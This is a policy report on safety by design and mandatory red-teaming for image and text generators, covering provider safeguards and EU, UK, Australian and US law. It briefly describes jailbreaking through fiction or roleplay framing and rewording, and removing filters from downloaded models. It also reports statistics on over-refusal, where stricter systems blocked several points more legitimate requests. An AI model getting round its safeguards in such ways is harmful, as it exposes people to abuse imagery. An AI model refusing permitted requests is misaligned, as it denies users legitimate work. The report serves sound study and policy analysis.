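# Safety by Design and Mandatory Red-Teaming for Generative AI: What the Rules Require and Whether They Reduce Harmful Outputs

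## How generators are safeguarded, and what a mandate would change

Safety by design means building protections against foreseeable harm into a product from the start, instead of adding them after someone reports harm. Red-teaming, which laws often call adversarial testing, means testing a system by trying to make it produce what it should not. Both ideas are older than generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. Lawmakers now apply both to providers, the companies and people who put generative AI systems on the market, because some users use these systems to make sexual images of people they know, child sexual abuse material (CSAM), or text that helps them hurt someone.

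Several large providers already do much of what a mandate would require voluntarily. The effect of a mandate is therefore the difference between what a provider does under the law and what it would have done anyway. Judging that difference requires knowing which safeguards exist and where each one applies. A safeguard here is any measure that makes a harmful output less likely, from cleaning the training data to closing an account.

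### A request to a text generator

OpenAI forbids users from asking ChatGPT to write messages that would win a child's trust for sexual purposes. Its *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes most of the safeguards against such a request.

The earliest safeguard, filtering the training data, came long before he typed anything. A language model learns from a vast collection of text, and the provider can remove abusive material from it so that the model has less to imitate. OpenAI removes CSAM and related exploitation material from its training data and reports confirmed CSAM to the authorities. Filtering gives only limited protection against a request like this one, because ordinary books and websites contain plenty about children and persuasion, and no provider could remove all of it.

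Once the model can continue a text fluently, the provider begins refusal training, using sample conversations that reward the model for declining harmful requests. This creates a tendency to refuse that is spread across the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Nobody can look up this tendency as a rule, and rewording a request may change the answer. Circumvention, also called jailbreaking, exploits this. OpenAI has seen users present sexual material about minors as fiction or roleplay in the hope that the model would comply.

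Because trained refusals sometimes fail, providers put separate filters around the model. A prompt filter checks the incoming message, and an output filter checks the reply. Many of these filters are classifiers, programs that sort text into permitted and forbidden. A newer kind takes a written policy along with the text and returns a verdict with its reasoning, so a developer can change the policy without training a new classifier. OpenAI has released two such models under the name gpt-oss-safeguard. According to TechInformed, the company concedes that classifiers trained on many labelled examples still do better on some complex risks, and that the computing power and time required can rule out checking everything all the time. A filter can also redirect a conversation instead of stopping it. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes sending conversations that show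 signs of acute distress to a different model.

The man may rephrase and try again, and at that point account monitoring matters more than any single filter. OpenAI's classifiers flag possible abuse, trained staff review the flagged cases, and the company bans offenders. In November 2026 it added a milder measure than a ban. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), ChatGPT now interrupts attempts to find abusive material with a warning and an offer of help, while OpenAI deletes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to closure of the account or a report to the authorities. OpenAI acknowledges that some banned users open new accounts, and its investigators look for them.

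OpenAI reports cases of CSAM and child endangerment to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports, which reviews them and passes them to the police. One user or image can lead to several reports, as OpenAI (2025) explains in its half-yearly figures, so a rising count does not necessarily mean more offenders. In the last step, the provider changes the training or the filters to keep the failures that users, reviewers and testers have found from recurring.

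### A request to an image generator

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for a nude version. The result would be non-consensual intimate material, a realistic sexual or nude depiction of an identifiable person who never agreed to it.

Safeguarding a generator also starts with its training data, but removing every abusive image from that data does not remove the ability to make one. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), by Thorn, an American nonprofit that develops technology against child sexual abuse, explains that some models can combine things they learned separately, such as adult sexual content and ordinary pictures of children. Thorn therefore asks developers of open models to keep pictures of children out of any training set that contains adult sexual content.

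OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the safeguards on the image generator that the company released in September 2026. A language model first compares the user's request with OpenAI's policies, and if it refuses, the request never reaches the image model. If the request passes, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, examines the words and the uploaded photograph together, because a photograph of a clothed colleague and the wording of a request may each be harmless alone but harmful in combination. The same safety model then inspects the finished picture and can withhold it. OpenAI also attaches metadata and an invisible watermark that identify the picture as synthetic. These marks help investigators and platforms trace an image, but they don't prevent anyone from making it.

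Providers use other tools to detect CSAM in uploads. Hash matching compares a digital fingerprint of the file with fingerprints of known abuse images, so it misses new ones. To find those, providers depend on classifiers, which miss some abusive images and wrongly flag some harmless ones. OpenAI estimated that the classifier it released in November 2026 would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, Newsroom America reported. A flagged image would then be about twice as likely to be real abuse, sparing reviewers much unnecessary and distressing work. Outsiders can seldom make such comparisons. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that platforms have relied on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers to find new CSAM, and that the makers of those classifiers have been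 reluctant to publish how well they work.

OpenAI tested the combined safeguards of its main Images 2.5 model with prompts written to elicit forbidden pictures. The system produced a harmless picture in 77.0% of cases, blocked the request or the result in 21.9%, and let an unsafe image through in 1.09%. Results varied widely by type of harm. Prompts about hate mostly produced harmless pictures, but sexual prompts did so only 10.4% of the time. The system blocked another 89.1% of sexual prompts and let unsafe images through for 0.52%, compared with 2.07% for the older version of the product. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the two versions, and the percentages are consistent with a test of only 193 sexual prompts, with one failure for the new model and four for the old.

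The 1.09% failure rate also does not measure how many unsafe images people receive. OpenAI warns that its test prompts do not resemble ordinary traffic. The Next Web reported that the company counts more than 3 billion images a week across its products. If one request in 100,000 resembled the test prompts, a 1.09% failure rate would let through about 330 unsafe images a week. The true share of such requests might be much higher or lower.

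Tighter filters can block or refuse more legitimate requests, which is called over-refusal. In the system card for its March 2025 image generator, OpenAI (2025) compared two set-ups on thousands of synthetic conversations. With the prompt and output filters alone, 96.9% of results were safe, and the system went ahead with 89.9% of the requests it should have accepted. When OpenAI added refusals by the chat model, the safe share rose to 97.5%, but the share of acceptable requests that went through fell to 83.0%. Whether a 0.6-point gain in safety justifies blocking nearly seven points more of the acceptable requests depends on what the extra failures would have been. A provider might accept that loss to prevent CSAM but not to prevent a rude cartoon.

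Nearly all safeguards applied after training depend on the provider running the model on its own servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where they can delete any output filter and don't need an account that a provider could close. Thorn therefore lists detecting abuse in prompts and outputs as a measure for closed systems, and cleaning training data as a measure for both closed and open systems.

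### Where the two ideas come from

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, did much to popularize the phrase "safety by design" online. It began developing the idea with industry in 2018, when the main concern was social media. eSafety's *Safety by Design* asks companies to anticipate, detect and eliminate harms before they occur, under three principles: providers are responsible for safety, users have control over their own safety, and companies are open about how well their measures work. The commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, compares this with seatbelts, which drivers now take for granted but which took a campaign to get into every car. For AI, the regulator also wants safeguards to continue after launch, and its submission on Australia's proposed AI rules called for constant monitoring for unanticipated harms (eSafety, 2024). It has since applied the phrase to particular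 products, including the chatbot Grok in a January 2026 statement carried by Medianet (2026).

The nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human adapted the idea to generative AI in 2024. In the Marketplace interview *Rethinking the lifecycle of AI when it comes to deepfakes and kids*, Thorn's Rebecca Portnoff credited eSafety with the framework and said that the new principles added detail. The principles set out concrete measures for developing, deploying and maintaining a model, and Thorn rates the expected effect of each measure. It rates cleaning the data and red-teaming as "significant" and writing a policy on permitted uses as "incremental". These ratings are expert estimates and are not based on measured outcomes. Thorn lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI among the companies that have committed to the principles. Meta (2024) also committed, but said it would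 apply them "as appropriate".

Safety by design requires someone to foresee a harm so that it can be eliminated before it occurs. Howell (2026), in *Is Safety by Design Ever Feasible in an Uncertain World*, doubts that this is possible in general. The objection has some force for a tool that accepts any sentence as input. It has less force for the harms at issue here, because it is easy to foresee that users will ask an image generator for nudes of real people.

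The term "red-teaming" comes from military exercises in which a red team played the enemy and looked for weaknesses in its own side's plans. People in computer security adopted it for hired attackers who break into a client's network to show how a criminal could. Around 2022, researchers began red-teaming generative models. Thorn lists two papers from that year as background reading on the subject, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, by Deep Ganguli and colleagues, and a study by Javier Rando and colleagues of the safety filter on Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator.

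Red-teaming a generator gives less clear-cut results than testing a network, where a hired attacker either gets in or does not. Somebody has to decide whether a paragraph or a picture counts as harmful, and the same prompt can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. Testers therefore usually report an attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that yield a harmful output. According to IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists, regulators like red-teaming partly because these systems are so open-ended. It is hard to write a numerical safety standard for a machine that can produce almost anything, and easier to give independent testers a list of the worst outcomes and have them try to produce them.

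In practice, safety by design and red-teaming depend on each other, because design determines which safeguards a product has and red-teaming shows whether they work. Thorn wants developers to test throughout development and use each round of findings to make the next version of the model less able to produce the same content from the same query. This is a modest standard, because a provider could meet it by patching the model against the exact wording a tester used, even if a paraphrase still produced the content.

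### What a law can require

A law can require a provider to carry out an activity (a process duty) or to achieve a result, such as preventing a kind of image (an outcome duty). The European Union's AI Act imposes a process duty by requiring providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to put them through adversarial testing. Taken alone, that requirement is met once a provider has tested properly, even if the model does badly. The European ban on nudification systems is close to an outcome duty because it defines what is forbidden by the images a system makes.

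An inspector can check a process duty from documents, but a provider can meet it with a weak test. An outcome duty targets the harm directly, but no provider can promise that a system will never fail, and to enforce the duty, a regulator must find out what users actually received. A provider that fears penalties for any failure also has a reason to make its system refuse too many requests. Either duty would remove the discretion that a pledge like Meta's leaves the company, and would cover companies that never made a pledge.

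### From a mandate to less harm

A requirement to test and to build in safeguards reduces harm only if four things happen.

1. Providers really carry out the tests, and do so more thoroughly than they would have without the law.
2. The tests find the failures that users would meet.
3. Providers fix what the tests find, and the fixes hold.
4. Fewer harmful outputs then reach people in total, counting those that people make with other tools.

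A failure at any step can undo the work of the others. A company can test diligently for the wrong things. In the United States, as OpenAI points out, it cannot lawfully test with CSAM, so the gravest failures are among the hardest to look for. A company may also fail to act on the results of a good test, perhaps because the fix would block too many legitimate requests.

No single kind of evidence covers every step from a mandate to fewer harmful outputs. Later sections use legal texts and studies of companies to examine whether companies run the tests and act on the results. Laboratory experiments help show whether tests find real weaknesses and whether fixes withstand a determined attacker. Only observation of generators in use can show whether the total number of harmful outputs falls.

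Displacement, the movement of harmful use to another tool when one becomes stricter, makes the total number of harmful outputs easy to misjudge. Suppose a generator receives 1,000 requests for harmful images and fulfils 2% of them, producing 20 images. If better safeguards halve that rate and every user stays, it produces 10. But if ten of the requests go instead to a tool that fulfils every one, the total is back to about 20, even though the first provider can truthfully report that it halved its failure rate.

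How many people would switch to other tools depends on who they are. Thorn reported in 2024 that offenders who made new images of known victims mainly used models already in wide circulation, which they had trained further on abuse material. New duties on commercial providers would hardly affect these offenders. Teenagers who make fake nudes of classmates seem to behave differently. *Safety by Design* (Thorn, 2025) reports that 70% of the young people who admitted to making such images had downloaded the apps from their device's app store. People who use whatever tool is easiest to get may well give up when it stops working, but the figure shows only where they got the apps, not what they would have done without them.

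## What European Union law requires

The European Union regulates generative AI mainly through its AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to test them adversarially. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5, which lists prohibited practices, has also banned systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or CSAM.

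The testing duty applies to models, the trained cores that can power many products, while the ban applies to systems, the finished products built around a model, such as a chatbot or a photo editor. OpenAI has to follow both. A small company that builds a photo editor on someone else's model usually has to follow only the ban.

### Who has to test

Article 55 covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model is general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. It poses systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, so that its failures could do damage on a large scale. Because capabilities are hard to compare, the Act uses computing power as a stand-in and presumes systemic risk once training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A provider can dispute this presumption, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can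 designate a model below that threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users.

Providers of these models must evaluate them, conduct adversarial testing, assess and mitigate risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft and misuse, according to Foo's (2025) summary for Reuters. They must document the adversarial tests, which must aim to find and reduce systemic risks. A provider that discovers a serious weakness therefore can't just record it. But the Act sets no limit on the risk that may remain, so Article 55 mostly imposes procedural duties.

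A stand-alone image generator can fall under Article 55, though few are likely to. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission treats a model that turns text into images or video as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. The presumption of systemic risk starts at a hundred times that figure. The first public version of Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, according to its developers. Even at the chip's top advertised speed, that is roughly 1.7 × 10²³ operations, about one-sixtieth of the threshold for systemic risk. Newer generators have used more, but their providers seldom publish the figure, so outsiders can't rule out that one has crossed the threshold. An image generator that is part of a large chat model may exceed the threshold because of the chat model.

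### What the Code of Practice adds

The details of how to run a good test are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, not in Article 55 itself. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission that it has another adequate way of doing so.

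Signatories promise evaluations that are at least state of the art, and the Code lists red-teaming as one possible method. Their testers must try as hard to draw out a dangerous capability as a realistic attacker would. Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through a full assessment, or they searched early for suitable evaluators and found none. But signatories choose the evaluators themselves, and the second exception could apply often because the field has few qualified testers.

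Test results are of little use if nobody in the company has to act on them. The EU's GPAI Code of Practice requires signatories to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. Signatories must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) concentrates on how to divide the responsibilities, because it finds the greatest need for clarification there.

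The Code's main weakness on sexual images is its choice of risks. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. CSAM and non-consensual intimate images appear only among the examples of other risks that a signatory should consider. A provider could consider them, decide that they don't amount to a systemic risk of its model, and focus its red-teaming on bioweapons. Article 55 is therefore a weak safeguard against these image harms, even where it applies.

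Providers may rely on the Code to show that they comply, but following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance, as the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms.

The testing duty began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

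### What the ban covers

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation 2026/1744) mainly simplifies and postpones parts of the AI Act. Members of the European Parliament pushed for a ban on nudification to go with it. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026), a German guide to the new rules, attributes the largest wave of public attention to Grok, a chatbot whose users made large numbers of sexualized fakes of real people, including children, in early 2026. Earlier European rules dealt mainly with how platforms spread such pictures. Michael McNamara, who co-led Parliament's work on the law, described the new approach as "stopping it at source" (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

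The ban has two parts. Point (ba) of Article 5(1) covers realistic images, video or audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers CSAM as an older EU directive defines it, including wholly synthetic material, so it applies even when no real child is identifiable.

Recital 12, an explanatory paragraph in the preamble, sets the limits of point (ba). "Realistic" refers to the person and not the scene, so a lifelike nude of a colleague on the moon would count. Cartoons, physically impossible bodies, and realistic pictures that show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity would not count. An edit that puts a colleague in swimwear without her consent can therefore fall outside the ban even if it humiliates her. Point (ba) also doesn't cover changing the background of an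 existing intimate picture, but it does cover removing more clothing from the person shown. The exemption for minor edits, such as background changes, does not extend to CSAM.

The ban reaches a provider in either of two situations:

- The provider intends the system to generate the forbidden material.
- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system, which users can obtain without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

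Intention is the easier case to judge. A nudification service that advertises undressed pictures of anyone a customer photographs makes its purpose clear, and better filters would not make that purpose lawful. A company that makes explicit pictures of consenting adults may continue to operate, but under recital 12 it should collect reliable proof of consent from each person depicted.

The other situation covers ordinary generators and chatbots. Providers must control how the finished product uses its ability to depict naked bodies, but Recital 12 allows them to keep developing that ability. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), an explanation by the international association of hotlines for reporting abuse material, stresses that the law does not forbid image generators as a class.

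The ban is narrower for deployers, the Act's term for those who use an AI system other than for personal, non-professional purposes. It covers them only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material, so a deployer who generates a nude by accident is not in breach. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home is not a deployer and falls under criminal law instead, while the company whose app made it is subject to the AI Act. According to INHOPE, EU legislators provisionally agreed in June 2026 that the criminal directive should cover AI-generated CSAM and systems designed or adapted to make it. They had not formally adopted the text when the ban took effect.

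### What counts as "reasonable and adequate"

Recital 12 lists measures that a provider could use:

- data cleaning and refusal training;
- safe prompt design, output controls and filters on prompts while the system runs;
- classifiers that sort and block content;
- restrictions on use, and detection of abuse;
- channels through which people can report a problem and have the provider act on it.

OpenAI and other large providers already describe most of these safeguards. Because the list is illustrative, a provider can omit one without necessarily breaking the law, and adopting them all doesn't guarantee compliance. The list doesn't include watermarks, but a separate article of the Act requires machine-readable marks on synthetic content. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, notes that this duty began to apply to older generators on the same day as the ban.

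Measures must be reasonable for the particular system, which allows for differences in size, purpose and method of release. To be adequate, they must match the state of the art and, under the recital, "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden output. A provider that copies all of its best competitor's measures could still fail if they don't work in its own product. Article 5 contains no explicit duty to test, but a provider would struggle to demonstrate that a filter works without having tried to defeat it. The ban therefore creates a practical need for red-teaming in many companies that Article 55 doesn't cover. Recital 13 allows for lawful testing for compliance with the CSAM ban.

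Article 5 refers to safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while recital 12 also accepts a sufficient reduction in its likelihood. A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles. The recital's softer wording is still probably the better guide, because no filter for open-ended requests is perfect and a literal reading of Article 5 would outlaw almost every capable image generator.

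Providers must also plan for ordinary users getting round a filter, for example by choosing different words, as far as this is reasonably foreseeable. The ban makes an exception for cases where users obtain the material only through significant technical modification. Retraining a model on abuse images would presumably qualify. Switching off a detachable filter is a less clear case, because it may be trivial for a programmer and impossible for most other people.

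The duty continues after launch. The provider must correct any misuse it sees or hears of, and the article treats this correction as part of what the safeguards must achieve. A system with an excellent filter could therefore still be unlawful if nobody reads complaints. For a service on the provider's own website, recital 12 suggests tracking cases of misuse, within the limits of privacy law.

This part of the test is hardest to apply to open-weight releases, because a developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Recital 12 makes the duty to correct depend on how the provider released the system, and specifically mentions open-source releases. The developer could still fix the version it offers for download and warn people who have the old one. Köver explains that if someone else removes the safeguards, the altered version counts as a new system and that person is responsible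 for it. This protects a careful developer, but the authorities then have to find people who may be anonymous.

Under the AI Act, a model becomes a system only when somebody adds components such as a user interface. A developer who publishes only the trained parameters could therefore argue that the ban doesn't apply until someone builds a product with them, and Recital 12 doesn't settle whether that argument is correct.

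### A photo editor with one filter

Suppose a company with 20 employees sells a photo editor for tidying up holiday pictures. Users upload a photograph and type an instruction. A prompt filter rejects instructions that ask for nudity, but nothing checks the finished picture. The company licenses the image model from another firm, and the model can generate naked bodies.

The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider itself writes about it, including in advertisements. This company advertises its editor for clearing skies and removing photobombers, so the intended purpose is innocent. If it ran an advertisement hinting that the editor could also remove clothing, it might lose the case on that point.

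The company can easily foresee that some users will try to undress people in their photographs. To find out whether users can do so reproducibly, it hires testers, who write 200 requests for nudes of consenting adult volunteers in words an ordinary user might choose. Thirty requests produce a nude image, an attack success rate of 15%, and most of those thirty work again the next day. Nobody has modified the system. The forbidden output is now foreseeable and reproducible, so the company's defence depends on its safeguards.

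A single prompt filter looks weak compared with the state of the art. OpenAI's current image generator, for example, also checks the finished picture. The small company might argue that it can't afford a second model to do that, but programs that recognize nudity are old and widely available, and Stable Diffusion came with one in 2022. On these facts, an authority would have a good case that the editor is unlawful.

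If the company adds an output filter that catches 27 of the 30 pictures, the rate falls to 1.5%, and the question becomes much harder to answer. If each attempt had an independent 1.5% chance of success, a user who made 50 attempts would have a 53% chance of succeeding at least once. Suspending the account after five blocked attempts would reduce that chance to about 7%. Real attempts are not independent, and a suspended user may open another account, but the example shows why an authority would have to assess the safeguards together. It would also have to decide whether 7% is low enough, because the law gives no figure.

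If a customer reports a wording that gets past both filters and the company does not block it for three months, the company has neglected its duty to correct, however good its original test results were. It could avoid much of this trouble by refusing to edit any picture of a person, but the product would then be nearly useless for holiday photographs.

### The dispute over a pass mark

The wording of the ban responds to an objection that critics raised during the negotiations. In *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for the human rights organization AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) supported a ban but warned that nobody can guarantee that users won't get around a safeguard. Users share new methods in online forums. They therefore argued against holding a provider liable for every conceivable use of its product. They wanted liability to apply only to providers and deployers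 without adequate safeguards, and not to systems whose safeguards people can bypass only with considerable effort. They also feared that a broader rule would endanger open-source development.

The legislators adopted much of this, making the adequacy of safeguards part of the test and taking account of open-source releases. They did not adopt Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann's proposal that providers or deployers regularly review and test their safeguards, and the final law leaves testing implicit. They also left out the proposal that editing tools obtain consent for any picture of a real person, with exceptions for art and satire.

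If the law accepts that safeguards can fail but sets no maximum failure rate, a provider can spend heavily on filters and still not know whether its product is legal. A cautious provider may make its model refuse more harmless requests, while a careless one can insist that a 15% failure rate is good enough until an authority proves otherwise.

Defenders of open wording usually argue that a fixed limit would soon be out of date. The AI Act deliberately specifies only the outcome and refers to state-of-the-art methods, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* explains, and standards bodies then work out what those methods are. If the Act allowed a failure rate of 2%, a provider could stay at 2% after its competitors had reached 0.1%. A state-of-the-art standard becomes stricter as competitors improve, without a new vote in Parliament. A failure rate also depends on the test used.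 OpenAI's latest image generator failed about twice as often on the full set of test prompts as on the sexual prompts within it. Legislators would therefore have to fix the prompts along with the limit, and providers could then train their systems to pass that one test.

These are good reasons to keep a number out of the statute, but much weaker reasons to have no common measure at all. The Commission could publish a test method and a provisional benchmark and revise both every year. Technical standards could also set a method and a benchmark, but the first batch that the Commission requested covers high-risk systems, a separate category in the Act that includes some uses of AI in hiring and medicine. That batch won't set a limit on failures for a product such as a photo editor.

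The closest thing to official guidance on how the bans apply is a set of draft guidelines from the Commission. They supplement its existing guidelines on prohibited practices and are open for public comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The Commission published the draft on 2 December 2026, the day the ban began to apply, so companies had to prepare their products without it. Even the final version may not settle how the bans apply, because the Commission describes its existing guidelines as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union. A court ruling on the meaning of "adequate" could take years.

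### Who enforces the ban

Kitson describes national market surveillance authorities, which also police unsafe products, as the primary enforcers. In Germany this is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, which has received more than 40 new posts for its work on AI, Köver reports. But the Commission's AI Office is solely responsible for many of the largest products. These include systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms. The AI Office would therefore normally handle ChatGPT and Grok, while a national authority would handle a small service running on someone else's open-weight model. A national authority can ask the AI Office to act, and should hear within four months whether it will.

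The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* explains that individuals and organizations can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. The maximum fine for large companies is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a group with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €700 million. For small and medium-sized companies, Jarovsky notes, the lower figure applies, so a nudification service with a turnover of €1 million could owe at most €70,000. Its owners might treat that as a business expense, so the power to take the product off the market matters more than the fine against such a service.

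That power is hard to use against an anonymous operator outside Europe, even though the ban covers foreign providers that offer their systems in the EU. The Commission has therefore also turned to the companies that lead users to these services. On the day the ban took effect, it used the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, to question Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked whether nudification apps are available or spreading through their services, and what they do to stop people, including minors, from downloading illegal ones.

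## What British, Australian and American law requires

Britain, Australia and the United States have no single AI law like the European Union's. Britain made it a crime to supply a nudification tool, Australia requires some generators to test and repair their models, and American rules vary by state. A provider that sells the same image generator with the same filters in all three countries may comply with the law in one and owe large penalties in another.

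### Britain's ban on nudification tools

Since 29 June 2026, section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "generator of purported intimate images", which can be a program, a file or an online service. Prosecutors must show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant made or supplied the generator to create such images. They do not have to prove what the defendant intended.

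An operator who advertises pictures of undressed classmates would probably be guilty even if they called the service an art tool. The offence probably does not cover a general image generator that some people misuse, since few would describe it as a product for making nudes of real people. But the Act does not expressly exempt general tools, and a court might take a harsher view of a provider that promoted an explicit mode or ignored a loophole it knew about.

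An accused provider can still avoid conviction by proving that it took "all reasonable steps" to stop people using the tool to make such images without the depicted person's consent. The Act doesn't list these steps or mention red-teaming. Because the provider must prove this defence, dated records of tests and fixes would be some of its best evidence. In Britain, unlike under the EU ban, the adequacy of safeguards is decisive only if the reasonable-person test has already gone against the provider.

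The maximum sentence is three years in prison, and anyone sentenced to at least 12 months goes on the sex offenders' register. A director or manager who consents to a company's offence, or connives at it, is also guilty. The offence covers what British nationals and companies do abroad, but a foreign operator with no British ties is harder to prosecute. A hosting company that doesn't know what a customer has stored commits no offence if it promptly removes the generator or disables access to it once it finds out.

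The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published on 15 October, is non-statutory guidance for police forces, so developers still lack an official list of reasonable steps. Under a separate offence in force since 6 February 2026, users commit a crime if they create a fake intimate image of someone intentionally and without consent, as Olliers' *New Law Criminalises Deepfake Creation* explains. Section 72 of the 2026 Act also contains an offence for generators of child sexual abuse images, but Parliament left ministers to choose its starting date, and it had not begun by July 2026.

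### The gap in the Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires the services it covers to assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate measures against it. These duties mostly concern process, although Ofcom, the communications regulator, can judge whether the measures are good enough. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

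Parliament wrote the Act for search engines and "user-to-user" services, such as social networks, where people see what others post. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) points out that stand-alone chatbots do not fit neatly into either category. Ofcom could investigate X over Grok's images in January 2026 because X is a social network. A website that makes the same images but shows them only to the person who asked for them may have none of these duties.

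On 18 March 2026 the House of Lords tried to close the gap with criminal law, approving amendments that would have made it an offence to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act, and the Crime and Policing Act lets ministers do so by regulation. This power covers any internet service that can produce AI-generated content, so using it would bring many more chatbots under the Online Safety Act, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*. The power places no duties on providers until ministers use it.

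Extending the Act may be difficult. Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, expects chatbots to need tailored rules and thinks the legislation is already too prescriptive. Its usual remedies suit platforms that host content. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) describes the new Act's duty to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a report and prevent their re-upload. That duty does little about a generator that can make a new image each time. The *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (February 2026) sets out the two ministers' plan to make creating and requesting fake intimate images priority offences under the Online Safety Act. Services must act in advance against priority offences, so this would push the platforms already covered towards prevention.

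### Australia's enforceable standards

Of the three countries, Australia comes closest to compelling red-teaming for the harms this report covers. Since 22 December 2024, an enforceable standard written by the eSafety Commissioner has applied to "designated internet services", a broad category of websites and apps. The standard has specific rules for high-impact generative AI services, which let users produce material and could generate pornography, CSAM or other content that Australia's classification system restricts or bans.

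Their providers must regularly review and test their models for the risk that users will generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, then promptly adjust the models or add safeguards in response to what they find. This is still a process duty, with no maximum attack success rate, but it requires providers to fix problems as well as test for them. A service whose controls make the risk of high-impact material immaterial falls outside the category. A provider can therefore avoid some duties by making its product safer, if it can show that the controls work.

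For fake nudes of adults, which are not the focus of the testing duty, Australia relies mainly on eSafety's power to order the removal of an intimate image within 24 hours and on criminal penalties for people who share one.

The standard also covers model-sharing sites, where developers publish models for others to download. They must have terms of use against such material and act on breaches. Hugging Face, the best-known site, changed its terms in 2025 after eSafety raised concerns, and now requires account holders to reduce the risk that others will misuse their models. Enforcing such terms can remove a model from the site, but doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded.

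A company that breaches the standard risks a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million. Industry codes that took effect on 9 March 2026 also require companies to protect children from sexual and other harmful conversations with AI companions, including through age checks. Since May 2024, the government has also expected providers to consider safety when they design, build and maintain generative AI. These expectations are the closest Australian law comes to a general requirement for safety by design, but eSafety can penalize a company only for failing to report on them, not for failing to meet them.

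In November 2024 the Australian government promised to legislate a broader digital duty of care that would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. eSafety could then act against a service that was still dangerous after following every listed measure.

### Federal red-team reporting in the United States

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required American developers of the most powerful models to give the federal government the results of their red-team tests. The provisional threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The order focused mainly on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry.

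President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A few months earlier, the Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not completed the rule. The scheme therefore left almost no evidence on whether compulsory reporting improves safeguards.

US federal law deals with sexual images mainly after someone publishes them. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, and since May 2026 has required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It does not require makers of image generators to prevent their tools from producing such images. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill, the DEFIANCE Act, that would let victims sue users who create or share these fakes.

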